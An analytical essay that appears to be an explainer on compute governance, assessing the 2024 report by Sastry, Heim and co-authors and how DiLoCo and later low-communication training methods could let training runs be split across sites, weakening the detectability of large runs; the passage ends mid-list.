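# Low-communication training as a limit on compute governance: the 2024 report by Sastry, Heim and co-authors, and Arthur Douillard's DiLoCo

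## Why the report sees computing power as governable

Compute governance means using control over computing power, or knowledge about it, to pursue policy aims for artificial intelligence (AI). Specialists call computing power "compute" and measure it in chips or in the arithmetic operations that chips perform (FLOP, for floating-point operations). Governments do this kind of governance when they restrict exports of AI chips or pay for public computing centers.

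Developers have usually trained each large AI model on thousands of chips in one data center, which is hard to hide. Low-communication training methods let groups of chips that are far apart train one model over slow links by exchanging updates rarely or in compressed form. How much these methods could limit compute governance depends on which arguments for it assume that the chips are in one place.

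Sastry, Heim and colleagues made that case at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published on February 14, 2024. The report has nineteen authors, of whom five listed OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as an affiliation and four listed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. Most of the others worked at universities, including Cambridge, Oxford, Toronto, Georgetown and Harvard. One author was Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI.

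The report's title page states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, or endorsement by anyone's employer. The authors call their policy ideas "brief and exploratory" and disagree about which of them, if any, would be desirable. Four of the nineteen, including Heim and Anderljung, also wrote a summary for GovAI, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. It acknowledges that OpenAI's involvement raises the concern of a bias toward AI developers, and calls this suspicion "healthy". The bias could run in either direction, because rules that apply only to very large training runs burden companies like OpenAI, but the report also notes the objection that a licensing system could keep smaller competitors out. The factual claims about chips and data centers are easier to trust than the policy ideas, since outsiders can check most of those claims against market data.

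### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues begin with the importance of compute. They report that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months and had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Developers paid for this growth because a model's error on its training task falls predictably as compute, data and model size increase. The most capable models of the day (the "frontier") therefore tend to be those trained with the most compute, so a regulator who can find large amounts of compute has a good chance of finding these models.

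Data and algorithms matter too, but they are much harder to control. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. A chip is a physical object, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make computing power easier to govern: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain.

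*Detectability* comes from size. The AI supercomputers of early 2024 had tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households. The report's example, an Amazon system with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would need more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and their owners have to obtain permits and a power supply. By an estimate in the report, only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Single sites have since grown much larger. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, describes a 350-megawatt data center that xAI built in Memphis and planned to expand to 1,500 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a building does not reveal what runs inside it, that most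 large data centers hold general-purpose hardware, and that a determined owner could build underground at extra expense.

*Excludability* means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by refusing to sell it, refusing to rent it out or unplugging it. In 2024 most AI developers rented their chips, and outside China three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominated the rental market. Renting is still normal for frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Smuggling can get around exclusion, and the same page cites a very uncertain estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. But Chinese companies held only a little over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and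 Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to closing the gap.

*Quantifiability* covers two measurements. A regulator can work out a site's capacity by counting its chips and looking up their speed, memory and connection bandwidth. A developer can add up the operations used to train a model. Chip speeds and rental prices can then be used to convert those operations into chip-hours and dollars. Sastry and colleagues took 2 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and, for an H100 chip, a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second, 30% effective use of that speed and a rental price of about $5.60 per hour. This comes to about 19 million chip-hours and $100 million. They use the result as a floor for the cost of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report a model. The floor is very safe, since that many operations would cost about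 $520 million on the same assumptions. Outsiders can also estimate computing power across the whole industry, but only roughly. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, drawn from company accounts, analysts and press reports, mostly have 90% confidence intervals that span a factor of two.

The *concentrated supply chain* strengthens the other three properties. By the report's figures, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing the graphics processors (GPUs) that data centers use for AI. TSMC in turn depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Sastry and colleagues warned that these facts could change. So far they have changed little:

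- Epoch AI still puts TSMC's share of advanced manufacturing at about 90%.
- Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, found that ASML remained the only company with commercial EUV machines, and took the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of Chinese ones. China has since announced progress, but the gap is still wide, as Jo (2026) reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.
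- Ownership of the finished chips has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024.

Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties give governments three capacities. *Visibility* means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. *Allocation* means influencing which systems get built, when and by whom, by changing who has compute. *Enforcement* means preventing or responding to violations of AI rules, for example by cutting off a violator's access to chips.

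### Why large training runs sit in one place

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, chips process a batch of text and compare the model's predictions with the words that follow. They then compute a gradient, which gives the direction and amount of change in each parameter that would reduce the error. They adjust the parameters a little in that direction and repeat the process with the next batch, hundreds of thousands of times or more.

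One chip would take far too long, so developers divide the work. In data parallelism, the simplest way to do this, several copies of the model (replicas) train side by side, each on its own share of the batch. With N replicas, replica number i computes a gradient gᵢ from its share. The replicas then average their gradients, and every one of them applies the same update:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

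Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Because all replicas make the same change, they stay identical, and the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch.

Averaging the gradients requires the most communication. A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so it is about as large as the model. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes how every participant has to take part in the exchange before anyone can update. For a model with 671 billion parameters, at 32 bits per number, the gradient is about 2.7 terabytes at each step.

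Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, illustrate the effect of slow links with chips that need 4 seconds to process a batch. If the exchange then takes 1 second, the chips are idle 20% of the time. If it takes 60 seconds because it goes over the public internet, they work only 6.25% of the time. Four seconds is realistic, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of 6.2 seconds per step for training Meta's Llama model. Sixty seconds is optimistic for a large model on an ordinary connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, as in the example above. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about 8 days. Training requires about 235,000 exchanges,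 so it would take around 5,000 years.

Chips within each replica also exchange data. A frontier model does not fit on a single chip, so engineers place different layers on different chips or split individual calculations between them, and these chips have to pass intermediate results back and forth during every step. In practice, a replica is a group of chips with very fast connections, and the natural place to divide a training run is between replicas.

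Sastry and colleagues define a cluster as any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. They note that AI clusters usually sit in large data centers "to reduce inefficiencies from communication cost". This reason for concentration weakens if developers buy faster long-distance links or find ways to communicate less, as Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind did with DiLoCo three months before the report came out.

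### Which properties depend on concentration

Detectability depends most on the chips being in one place. The power demand, cooling equipment, permits and building size that reveal a large training run all result from this. The same chips in fifty ordinary buildings would use about as much electricity in total, but no single building would stand out.

TSMC and ASML hold the same position in the supply chain whether their customers put the chips in one data center or a hundred. Excludability is also mostly preserved, because a seller can still withhold chips from a small data center and an owner can still switch them off. Deciding whom to exclude becomes harder, though, since a cloud company that hosts one part of a training run may not know about the rest. Quantifiability is only partly preserved. The number of operations in a training run does not change with the location of the chips, so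 an honest developer can report it just as easily, but an inspector who wants to check it has to find all the sites and add up their operations.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the physical detectability of frontier training runs as "the foundational premise of compute governance", and warns that it could erode within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. The warning is reasonable, but "foundational" goes too far, because an export ban on chips works at the factory and the border and does not require anyone to detect a training run. Kryś and colleagues' narrower conclusion fits the four properties better. They argue that low-communication methods change how a developer can arrange compute but do not reduce the amount needed, so the developers with the most chips keep their lead and export controls stay relevant.

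### One owner or many

A training run can extend beyond a single data center in two ways, and the literature often uses one word for both. In multi-site training, one company splits a run across several data centers it controls. In the second, many owners pool their hardware over the internet. Kryś and colleagues propose "distributed" for runs with a central coordinator and "decentralised" for community runs without one. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both, as people in the field generally do, so readers have to check who owns the chips in each case.

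OpenAI and Google have already trained frontier models, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, across more than one data center, according to Kryś and colleagues, although the distances between the sites are not public. Multi-site training does not require low-communication methods if the owner can pay for good network links. Epoch AI worked out a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites connected by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber-optic cable. The model replicas would exchange full gradients at every step, in less than a quarter of a second. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can find the power, because these are simpler to run.

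Multi-site training is a fairly mild problem for a regulator. Each site in Epoch AI's scenario would draw hundreds of megawatts, so it would remain visible. One company would own the run, hold the permits and answer for violations. The regulator mainly needs to know that the sites are part of the same run.

A training run with many owners is harder to detect and to stop. Its hardware could sit in thousands of small data centers and private homes, in many countries, with no site large enough to attract attention. In the peer-to-peer designs that Kryś and colleagues describe, contributors join without anyone's approval, and if some machines drop out, the others reorganize and continue. It would not be obvious whom to order to stop. No project had fully achieved this by mid-2025, though some developers were aiming to. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on this kind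 of internet-based training staying far behind the frontier.

Sastry and colleagues used the term "decentralized training" for splitting one run across multiple data centers. Their definition doesn't specify how many owners those data centers have.

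## What the report says about decentralized training

Sastry and colleagues discuss decentralized training only in three footnotes and a few sentences of the main text, mostly in the chapter on the limits of compute governance.

### The passages

In the background chapter (Section 2.A), Sastry and colleagues write without qualification that large-scale training and large-scale use of AI both "require centralized, high-performance computing systems". They first express doubt in Section 3.B.1, where they call AI supercomputers highly detectable but add in footnote 35 that training across many data centers, or on lower-quality chips, might undermine this if it became more viable. Lower-quality chips extend the concern beyond location, because export controls cover only the most advanced chips.

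In Section 3.B.4, Sastry and colleagues argue that regulators could reach much of the compute behind frontier models because it sits in relatively few data centers. In footnote 54, they expect "edge" devices such as smartphones to run many AI models, but not to train or run the most powerful ones, which need high-bandwidth connections between chips. They cite no source for this, and low-communication methods aim to reduce this need for bandwidth. Even with such methods, frontier models would be far too large for phones. A proposal in Section 4.C to cap the number of chips that can be linked at full speed also assumes that frontier training needs heavy communication, and the discussion there does not mention decentralized training.

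The fullest treatment is in Section 5.A, under the heading "Algorithmic and hardware progress". Sastry and colleagues hold that, other things being equal, compute governance works better under three conditions:

- reaching a given level of capability takes a large amount of compute;
- each unit of compute is expensive;
- using a large amount of compute requires a large data center.

Sastry, Heim and their co-authors explain the condition about data centers in footnote 125. Large data centers are less common, easier to detect and more expensive to build. They are also more likely to host large training runs, because keeping a run in one place is efficient.

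Sastry and colleagues think all three conditions are slowly weakening. Better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given result, and better chips reduce the price of each operation. "Major progress in communication-efficient training" could let developers split a run across several smaller data centers without reducing its total compute. That would make it harder to tell which data centers could take part in a large run. Sastry and colleagues do not know how long the three trends will last, and conclude that compute becomes "somewhat less governable" each year.

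Sastry and colleagues return to the subject in Section 5.B, where they recommend that governments not regulate consumer hardware. They see no fundamental barrier to training a model on many linked gaming processors, either in one cluster or through "massively decentralized training", though they describe the latter as "currently technically infeasible". They expect a loss of performance but doubt that it would always deter a motivated actor. If such training became practical, governments might have to rely more on tools other than compute governance.

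The report calls only the most extreme case of decentralized training "infeasible," which is a strong word for a claim without a source or a stated scale. Splitting a run between two data centers owned by the same company also counts as decentralized training under the definition in Section 5.A, and the report doesn't call that infeasible.

### The one study cited

The only work that Sastry and colleagues cite on splitting up training runs is *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments* (2022). In it, Yuan, He and colleagues studied how to train a language model on graphics processors scattered around the world. They had idle consumer hardware in mind. Manufacturers shipped 101 million graphics processors for PCs in the last quarter of 2021, and Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had used more than 40,000 at once.

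They leave the training calculation unchanged and look for the best way to distribute it. They divide the model into stages of consecutive layers and each batch of text into smaller portions. Every processor handles one stage for one portion. This creates two kinds of traffic: processors with the same stage have to average their gradients, and processors with the same portion have to pass intermediate results from one stage to the next.

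Sending c bytes over a link with delay α and bandwidth β takes α + c/β seconds. If D processors share a stage with a gradient of c bytes, each is responsible for averaging one part in D of it. Yuan and colleagues model the time for the exchange as

exchange time = max over processors of Σ 2 × (α + c / (D × β))

where the sum runs over a processor's links to the other D − 1. The factor of 2 is there because the pieces travel out for averaging and then back. The maximum is there because everyone waits for the slowest processor. To the time for the slowest group they add the time for passing results along the best route through the stages. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for an assignment with a low total, by repeatedly combining good assignments, improving the results and discarding the worst. In effect, it puts the heaviest traffic on the fastest links.

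Yuan and colleagues tested this on 64 Nvidia V100 processors with a 1.3-billion-parameter model built like OpenAI's GPT-3. They slowed the links between processors to match the delays and bandwidths measured between eight cloud regions in North America, Europe and Asia. On this simulated worldwide network, their system ran up to 4.8 times faster than Megatron, a standard training system. It was 1.7 to 3.5 times slower than standard systems in a real data center, although the simulated network could be 100 times slower than the data center's. The choice of assignment changed the speed by a factor of up to 2.7.

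These are good results for a small model on fairly good connections. Even the slowest simulated link carried 300 megabits per second, five times the home upload speed in Epoch AI's calculation. Yuan and colleagues trained the model only partway and assumed that no processor dropped out. By their figures, a full training run would take the 64 processors a week. At peak speed, they would perform about 5 × 10²¹ operations in that time, roughly one four-thousandth of the report's figure for GPT-4.

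The study is also an odd source for a claim about communication-efficient training, because its processors still exchange full gradients at every step. That traffic grows with the model, and each gradient for a model of 671 billion parameters would be about 500 times as large as in the experiment. The study therefore gives little reason to expect decentralized training at the frontier. DiLoCo would have been a more relevant source because it reduces the communication itself, but it is not in the reference list. The date alone does not explain the omission, since the list includes other papers from November 2023 and some from January 2024.

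### Relative and absolute capability

Sastry and colleagues do not think the weakening of the three conditions defeats compute governance. They take their reason from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Pilz and Heim also co-wrote the report, so the citation is not independent support.

Pilz and colleagues start from a simple model, p = f(i). Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, p is the performance of the resulting AI model, and f is "compute efficiency". It combines the number of operations a dollar buys with the performance those operations yield. As chips and algorithms improve, f rises for everyone, with two effects:

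- The *access effect* is that a given performance becomes cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the largest budgets also move ahead.

The report's argument then runs as follows:

1. Cheaper training lets more and more actors reach any given level of capability. Training that does not need a large data center makes this easier still.
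2. The largest investors benefit from the same improvements, and they can also increase their spending faster than others.
3. As long as more compute keeps producing more capable models, these investors stay ahead. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear in their models first.
4. There are only a few such investors, so governments can regulate their behavior through compute.

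Regulating a few developers covers the main risks if they come from whichever models are the most capable at the time. But a model that could help someone design a pathogen would remain dangerous after better models had overtaken it. Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers can use their better models for defense, for example to find software vulnerabilities before attackers do. They doubt this works everywhere, since even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They claim only that overseeing large investors helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

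Sastry and colleagues name two developments that could undermine the argument. The first is that scaling stops improving performance much, in which case the leaders would stop extending their lead. Pilz and colleagues give the example of classifying handwritten digits, where accuracy has been over 99% since the early 2000s and a bigger budget no longer gives a meaningful lead. The second is that decentralized training "becomes feasible". The report does not explain how this would undermine the argument, and there are two quite different ways it could.

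In the formula, i is the amount a single developer can spend. If many owners could pool their hardware in one run, their budgets would add up, and a large enough group might catch up with the leaders. A leading developer could also stay in the lead but split its training runs so that regulators could not find them. The model of Pilz and colleagues covers who can afford which performance but not where the chips are, so it cannot be used to show that regulators would find the leaders.

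Splitting a training run between a company's own data centers, as OpenAI and Google have done, does not by itself invalidate the argument for compute governance, because the company is still easy to identify.

### Whether high costs rescue the argument

Sastry and colleagues respond to their own exception in footnote 129, writing that decentralized training may let more actors reach a certain capability, but that "such efforts would likely still be enormously resource-intensive". Because this reply is about resources, it is a stronger answer to the concern that actors could pool compute than to the concern that they could conceal training.

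The report's case for compute governance mostly holds for frontier models, even if small owners pool their hardware. Such a group would need about as many operations as a leading developer, plus extra hardware or time to make up for slow links. With the slowdown that Yuan and colleagues measured, it would need 1.7 to 3.5 times as much processor time. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a coalition without them would start far behind even in the very unlikely event that everyone else joined.

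High costs do much less to prevent concealment, because a state or large company with a frontier run to hide can already afford one. The run would be so large that each site would be hard to hide even in Epoch AI's 23-site scenario, and the owner would also have to buy a very large number of chips from a few suppliers without attracting attention. The argument therefore still holds for frontier runs, but it depends on the concentrated supply chain as well as the cost.

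The reply fails for models a few years behind, because the access effect keeps reducing the resources required. The report's figures for GPT-4 illustrate this. About 19 million chip-hours equals some 8,800 H100 chips running for 90 days. At the report's power figure for H100 systems, those chips would draw about 11 megawatts before cooling. That load is noticeable in one place, but if it were split across fifty sites, each would have about 180 chips and draw about 0.2 megawatts.

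Better algorithms could make the run much smaller within three years. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If language models improved at the same rate, a model as good as GPT-4 would need one sixteenth of the compute after three years. Training it would take about 550 H100 chips 90 days, draw 0.7 megawatts and cost around $7 million at the report's rental price. Such a project would no longer be "enormously resource-intensive". The rate for language models could well be different, and Pilz and colleagues had little evidence on it. They do mention that the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 training cost, though part of that saving came from cheaper hardware.

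A training run on 550 chips could fit in one unremarkable data center, so its owner would not need decentralized training to avoid notice. Many actors would not need to train a model at all, because some developers let anyone download their models' parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. Decentralized training would therefore help most with concealing the training of models only slightly behind the frontier. Those runs are still large enough to stand out in one building, but may be small enough to go unnoticed when split among many. Decentralized training would shorten the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it spreads to actors whom regulators cannot easily find.

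### What the authors left out

That interval is central to the report's view of what compute governance can achieve. In Appendix B, which lists eight research directions, Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute governance may influence "not whether but *when*" certain capabilities become available, and ask how society should use the time it gains. Other items cover the limits of scaling, how to verify compute use, and AI companies moving to countries with lighter rules. None of the eight covers how far decentralized training could go or how a regulator might detect it. In the conclusion, Sastry and colleagues predict that progress in hardware and software will erode many compute governance mechanisms, but again they don't mention that training runs could be spread out.

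The omission is more serious in GovAI's summary, which is much shorter and likely to reach more policymakers. Heim and colleagues repeat the argument about relative and absolute capability almost word for word, but stop before the sentence with the two exceptions. They keep the condition that scaling must continue to produce gains, but never mention decentralized training. They also write that the tens of thousands of chips needed for advanced AI "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously", but omit the warning in footnote 35 of the full report about its claim of detectability.

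## What DiLoCo and its successors changed

Yuan and colleagues kept a full exchange of gradients at every training step and looked for better routes for it. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) makes the exchange infrequent. Douillard, Feng and colleagues introduced the method in *DiLoCo* (2023). They adapted it from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model using data that stays on each device. They designed it for "islands" of chips, with fast connections inside each island and slow ones between them.

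### How the method works

DiLoCo repeats the following round until training ends:

1. All N replicas start from the same shared weights, θ_old.
2. Each replica trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, which adapts the step size of each parameter to that parameter's recent gradients. Replica i ends up with weights θᵢ.
3. Each replica works out how far it has moved, Δᵢ = θ_old − θᵢ. The replicas then average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N. This is the only exchange in the round.
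4. A second, "outer" optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights.

The outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which can be written as

v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

Here v is a running total of past differences, μ (often 0.9) sets how slowly old differences fade from that total, and η is the outer step size. If the replicas keep moving in the same direction, momentum moves the shared weights further in that direction. Without momentum and with η = 1, the new weights would be the plain average of the replicas' weights. Douillard and colleagues found that an outer optimizer without momentum performed poorly.

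Each exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism, but there are H times fewer. The replicas drift apart between exchanges, so the result is no longer the same as training on one big machine, and its quality can only be determined by experiment.

The 2023 experiments used small models, with 60, 150 and 400 million parameters. The main experiment began with 24,000 steps of ordinary training for a 150-million-parameter model. Eight replicas then trained for 64,000 more steps, synchronizing every 500. The final perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, was 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism with the same computation and data reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. Starting DiLoCo from random weights raised perplexity by only about 0.1. Using the same computation for eight times as many ordinary updates lowered perplexity to 14.72 but took eight times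 as long.

Adding replicas soon brought little benefit. Going from 8 to 64 used eight times the computation and improved perplexity by only 0.06. Each island also has to hold a complete replica, so DiLoCo still needs clusters, although several smaller ones can replace a large one.

### What rare exchanges save

For a model with 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, a full update is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, and takes 1,600 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. If a site needs 10 seconds for each training step, sending the update takes as long as 160 steps. Later versions of DiLoCo also round every number in the update to 4 bits, which cuts the sending time to 400 seconds.

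| Exchange | Computing per round | Sending per round | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 10 s | 1,600 s | 0.6% |
| Every 500 steps, 16 bits | 5,000 s | 1,600 s | 76% |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 5,000 s | 400 s | 93% |

A run of 100,000 steps would take about five years with an exchange at every step, 15 days with one every 500 steps, and 12.5 days if the exchanges every 500 steps also used 4-bit updates.

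These figures exclude the time to receive the averaged update, the network delay and the wait for the slowest site, all of which would lengthen each round. They also exclude the option of computing during the exchange, which would reduce idle time, and any harm to the model from sites training separately for 500 steps. The figures also depend on the 10-second step. A site with ten times as many chips might finish a step in one second, and sending 16-bit updates would then take up most of each round again.

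### Larger models and smaller updates

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to DiLoCo. Replicas exchange a few layers at a time, which lowers the peak load on the link. They keep training while the data is in transit, and they send 4-bit updates. The largest comparison used two replicas of a 1-billion-parameter model, 100 steps between exchanges and 250 billion tokens (word fragments). Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11, and both reached a loss (prediction error) of 2.45. Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly higher than ordinary training on two question-answering tests but lower on a third, ARC-Easy (41.9% against 44.2%).

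Two replicas are an easy test of DiLoCo. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) varied both the number of replicas and the size of the model, with an exchange every 30 steps. For each model size, they used the same amount of training data regardless of the number of replicas. The table shows the change in loss compared with ordinary training, where a plus sign means that DiLoCo did worse.

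| Replicas | 35 million parameters | 2.4 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.7% | −0.1% | −0.2% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.1% | no run |

The penalty for splitting up a training run shrinks as models grow. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo scales better than ordinary training, but their largest runs support this only for two replicas. The curves they fitted to models of up to 2.4 billion parameters imply that DiLoCo with four replicas should overtake ordinary training at roughly 4 billion parameters, but it was still behind at 10 billion.

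Making up a small difference in loss can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one replica to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need about 1.5 times as many operations for the same performance. Extending the trend to 10,000 replicas gives a factor of six, but the true figure could be quite different because that is a long way to extrapolate from eight.

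Charles and colleagues also simulated the network speed needed to keep chips busy half the time while training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Ordinary training needs 324 gigabits per second between sites, and DiLoCo with 300 steps between exchanges needs 1.7. This greatly weakens the premise that frontier training needs very fast links between all its chips. But 1.7 gigabits per second is 28 times the typical home upload speed, and each site would need enough chips to hold a model of that size.

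### Problems after fine-tuning

Most of these studies measure a model's loss at the end of pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. Developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, took a model of about 550 million parameters through the whole process, using eight replicas. After fine-tuning, the DiLoCo model scored 24.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, while a model trained in the ordinary way scored 33.0%. Returning to ordinary training after pretraining did not restore the lost performance, and Acker and colleagues concluded that DiLoCo had irreversibly distorted the model's internal representations.

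That conclusion is probably too strong. Acker and colleagues' DiLoCo model already had a loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher after pretraining, while Charles and colleagues found a gap of about 0.045 for the same model size and number of replicas. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because the data differed and Acker and colleagues exchanged updates less often. Still, a gap more than three times as large suggests that their run was poorly tuned. Larger models, including Covenant-72B, described below, have also done better after fine-tuning. Acker and colleagues' study is still a good reason not to rely on loss alone.

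### Training over the internet

The first notable test outside Google came in 2024, when the company Prime Intellect released OpenDiLoCo, an open version of the method. The company used it to train a model with about a billion parameters across three countries on two continents, and the chips were computing 90–95% of the time. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100 chips at 14 locations. The exchanges took longer in this run, about 8 minutes after every 38 minutes of computing.

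In 2025 another group developed a variant called DiLoCoX and used it on a much larger model, with 107 billion parameters, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). The group reported a 357-fold speedup over ordinary training on 1-gigabit links, but they trained the model only partway and simulated the slow links in software.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious completed run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. A blockchain system rewarded participants, and a validator program tested whether each update improved the model before including it. At least 70 participants contributed in total, with an average of 17 and a maximum of 20 per round.

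Replicas exchanged updates every 30 steps but sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers, rounded to 2 bits each. Each replica stored what it left out and added it to later updates. Including the data needed to locate each number, an update was about 146 times smaller than a full one.

Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of computing, on connections limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These figures are inconsistent, because a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is still about 2 gigabytes, which takes more than 140 seconds to upload at 110 megabits per second. Downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take about 10 minutes. At those speeds, the chips would have been computing about 62% of the time, not the reported 94.5%. The 70 seconds would make sense if the speeds were in megabytes per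 second, which is eight times faster, but then the run needed connections well above ordinary home internet.

The finished model was roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on almost twice as much text. It scored higher than Llama 2 on MMLU (67.1% against 65.6%) but lower on several other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). After fine-tuning, it did much worse on grade-school mathematics than K2, a model of similar size trained on a conventional cluster (63.9% against 79.0%). Differences in training data could explain part of this.

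Covenant-72B weakens the premise of a single site more than any earlier run because its chips had many owners as well as many locations. But each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-center chips, so the run was not the "massively decentralized" training on gaming processors that Sastry and colleagues called technically infeasible. At Epoch AI's price of $3 million for a rack of 72 similar chips, eight would cost about $330,000.

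Smaller machines can take part if the model is split between them. The company Pluralis Research has done this by compressing the intermediate results that pass between layers, and according to Epoch AI it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network. Reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is easier to spread across machines because most of the work is generating attempts. Prime Intellect used distributed reinforcement learning on more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model.

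### Training across one company's data centers

Google has continued to develop DiLoCo for its own data centers. In the original method, every replica waits for the slowest one at each exchange. Douillard, Rush and colleagues removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central program collects updates from whichever replicas are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends back the result. If one site fails, the others continue training. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, the hardware did useful work 88% of the time with eight replicas, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could also drop failed chips. In real training runs on models of up to 9 billion parameters, test scores matched those of ordinary training.

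Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post on Google DeepMind's website, reports a real long-distance training run. The team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The links between regions ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centers can provide, so the company did not need to build a special network.

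The method also works with a mix of older and newer chips. In one test with a 2-billion-parameter model, replicas on two generations of Google's chips matched the results of a version in which every replica waited for the slowest. This is relevant to Sastry and colleagues' concern that developers might train on lower-quality chips, although a slower chip still contributes less work.

Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site run would perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days, a hundred times as many as were used to train xAI's Grok 4. To exchange full gradients, its dedicated cables would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. If the 400-fold saving from Streaming DiLoCo carried over, the run would need only about 15 terabits per second, well within the capacity of one such cable, so the special network could be smaller or unnecessary. But nobody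 has tested the method on a model close to the 72 trillion parameters in that scenario.

Companies have a strong motive to spread training across sites, whichever method they choose. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect data centers across regions. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer several sites once a cluster needs more than 10 gigawatts.

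### The distance to the frontier

Runs over the public internet are much further behind. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not narrow this gap, since it took about 5 × 10²³ operations (by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token), roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total and one fortieth of the report's figure for GPT-4.

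The gap has been closing quickly. Internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about 5-fold. If both trends continued, the two would meet after about five and a half years, in 2031. Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth is unlikely to prevent this and that the harder problem is to gather enough chips. It uses two existing networks as a guide:

- Folding@home, the volunteer project, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, as many as GPT-4 took.
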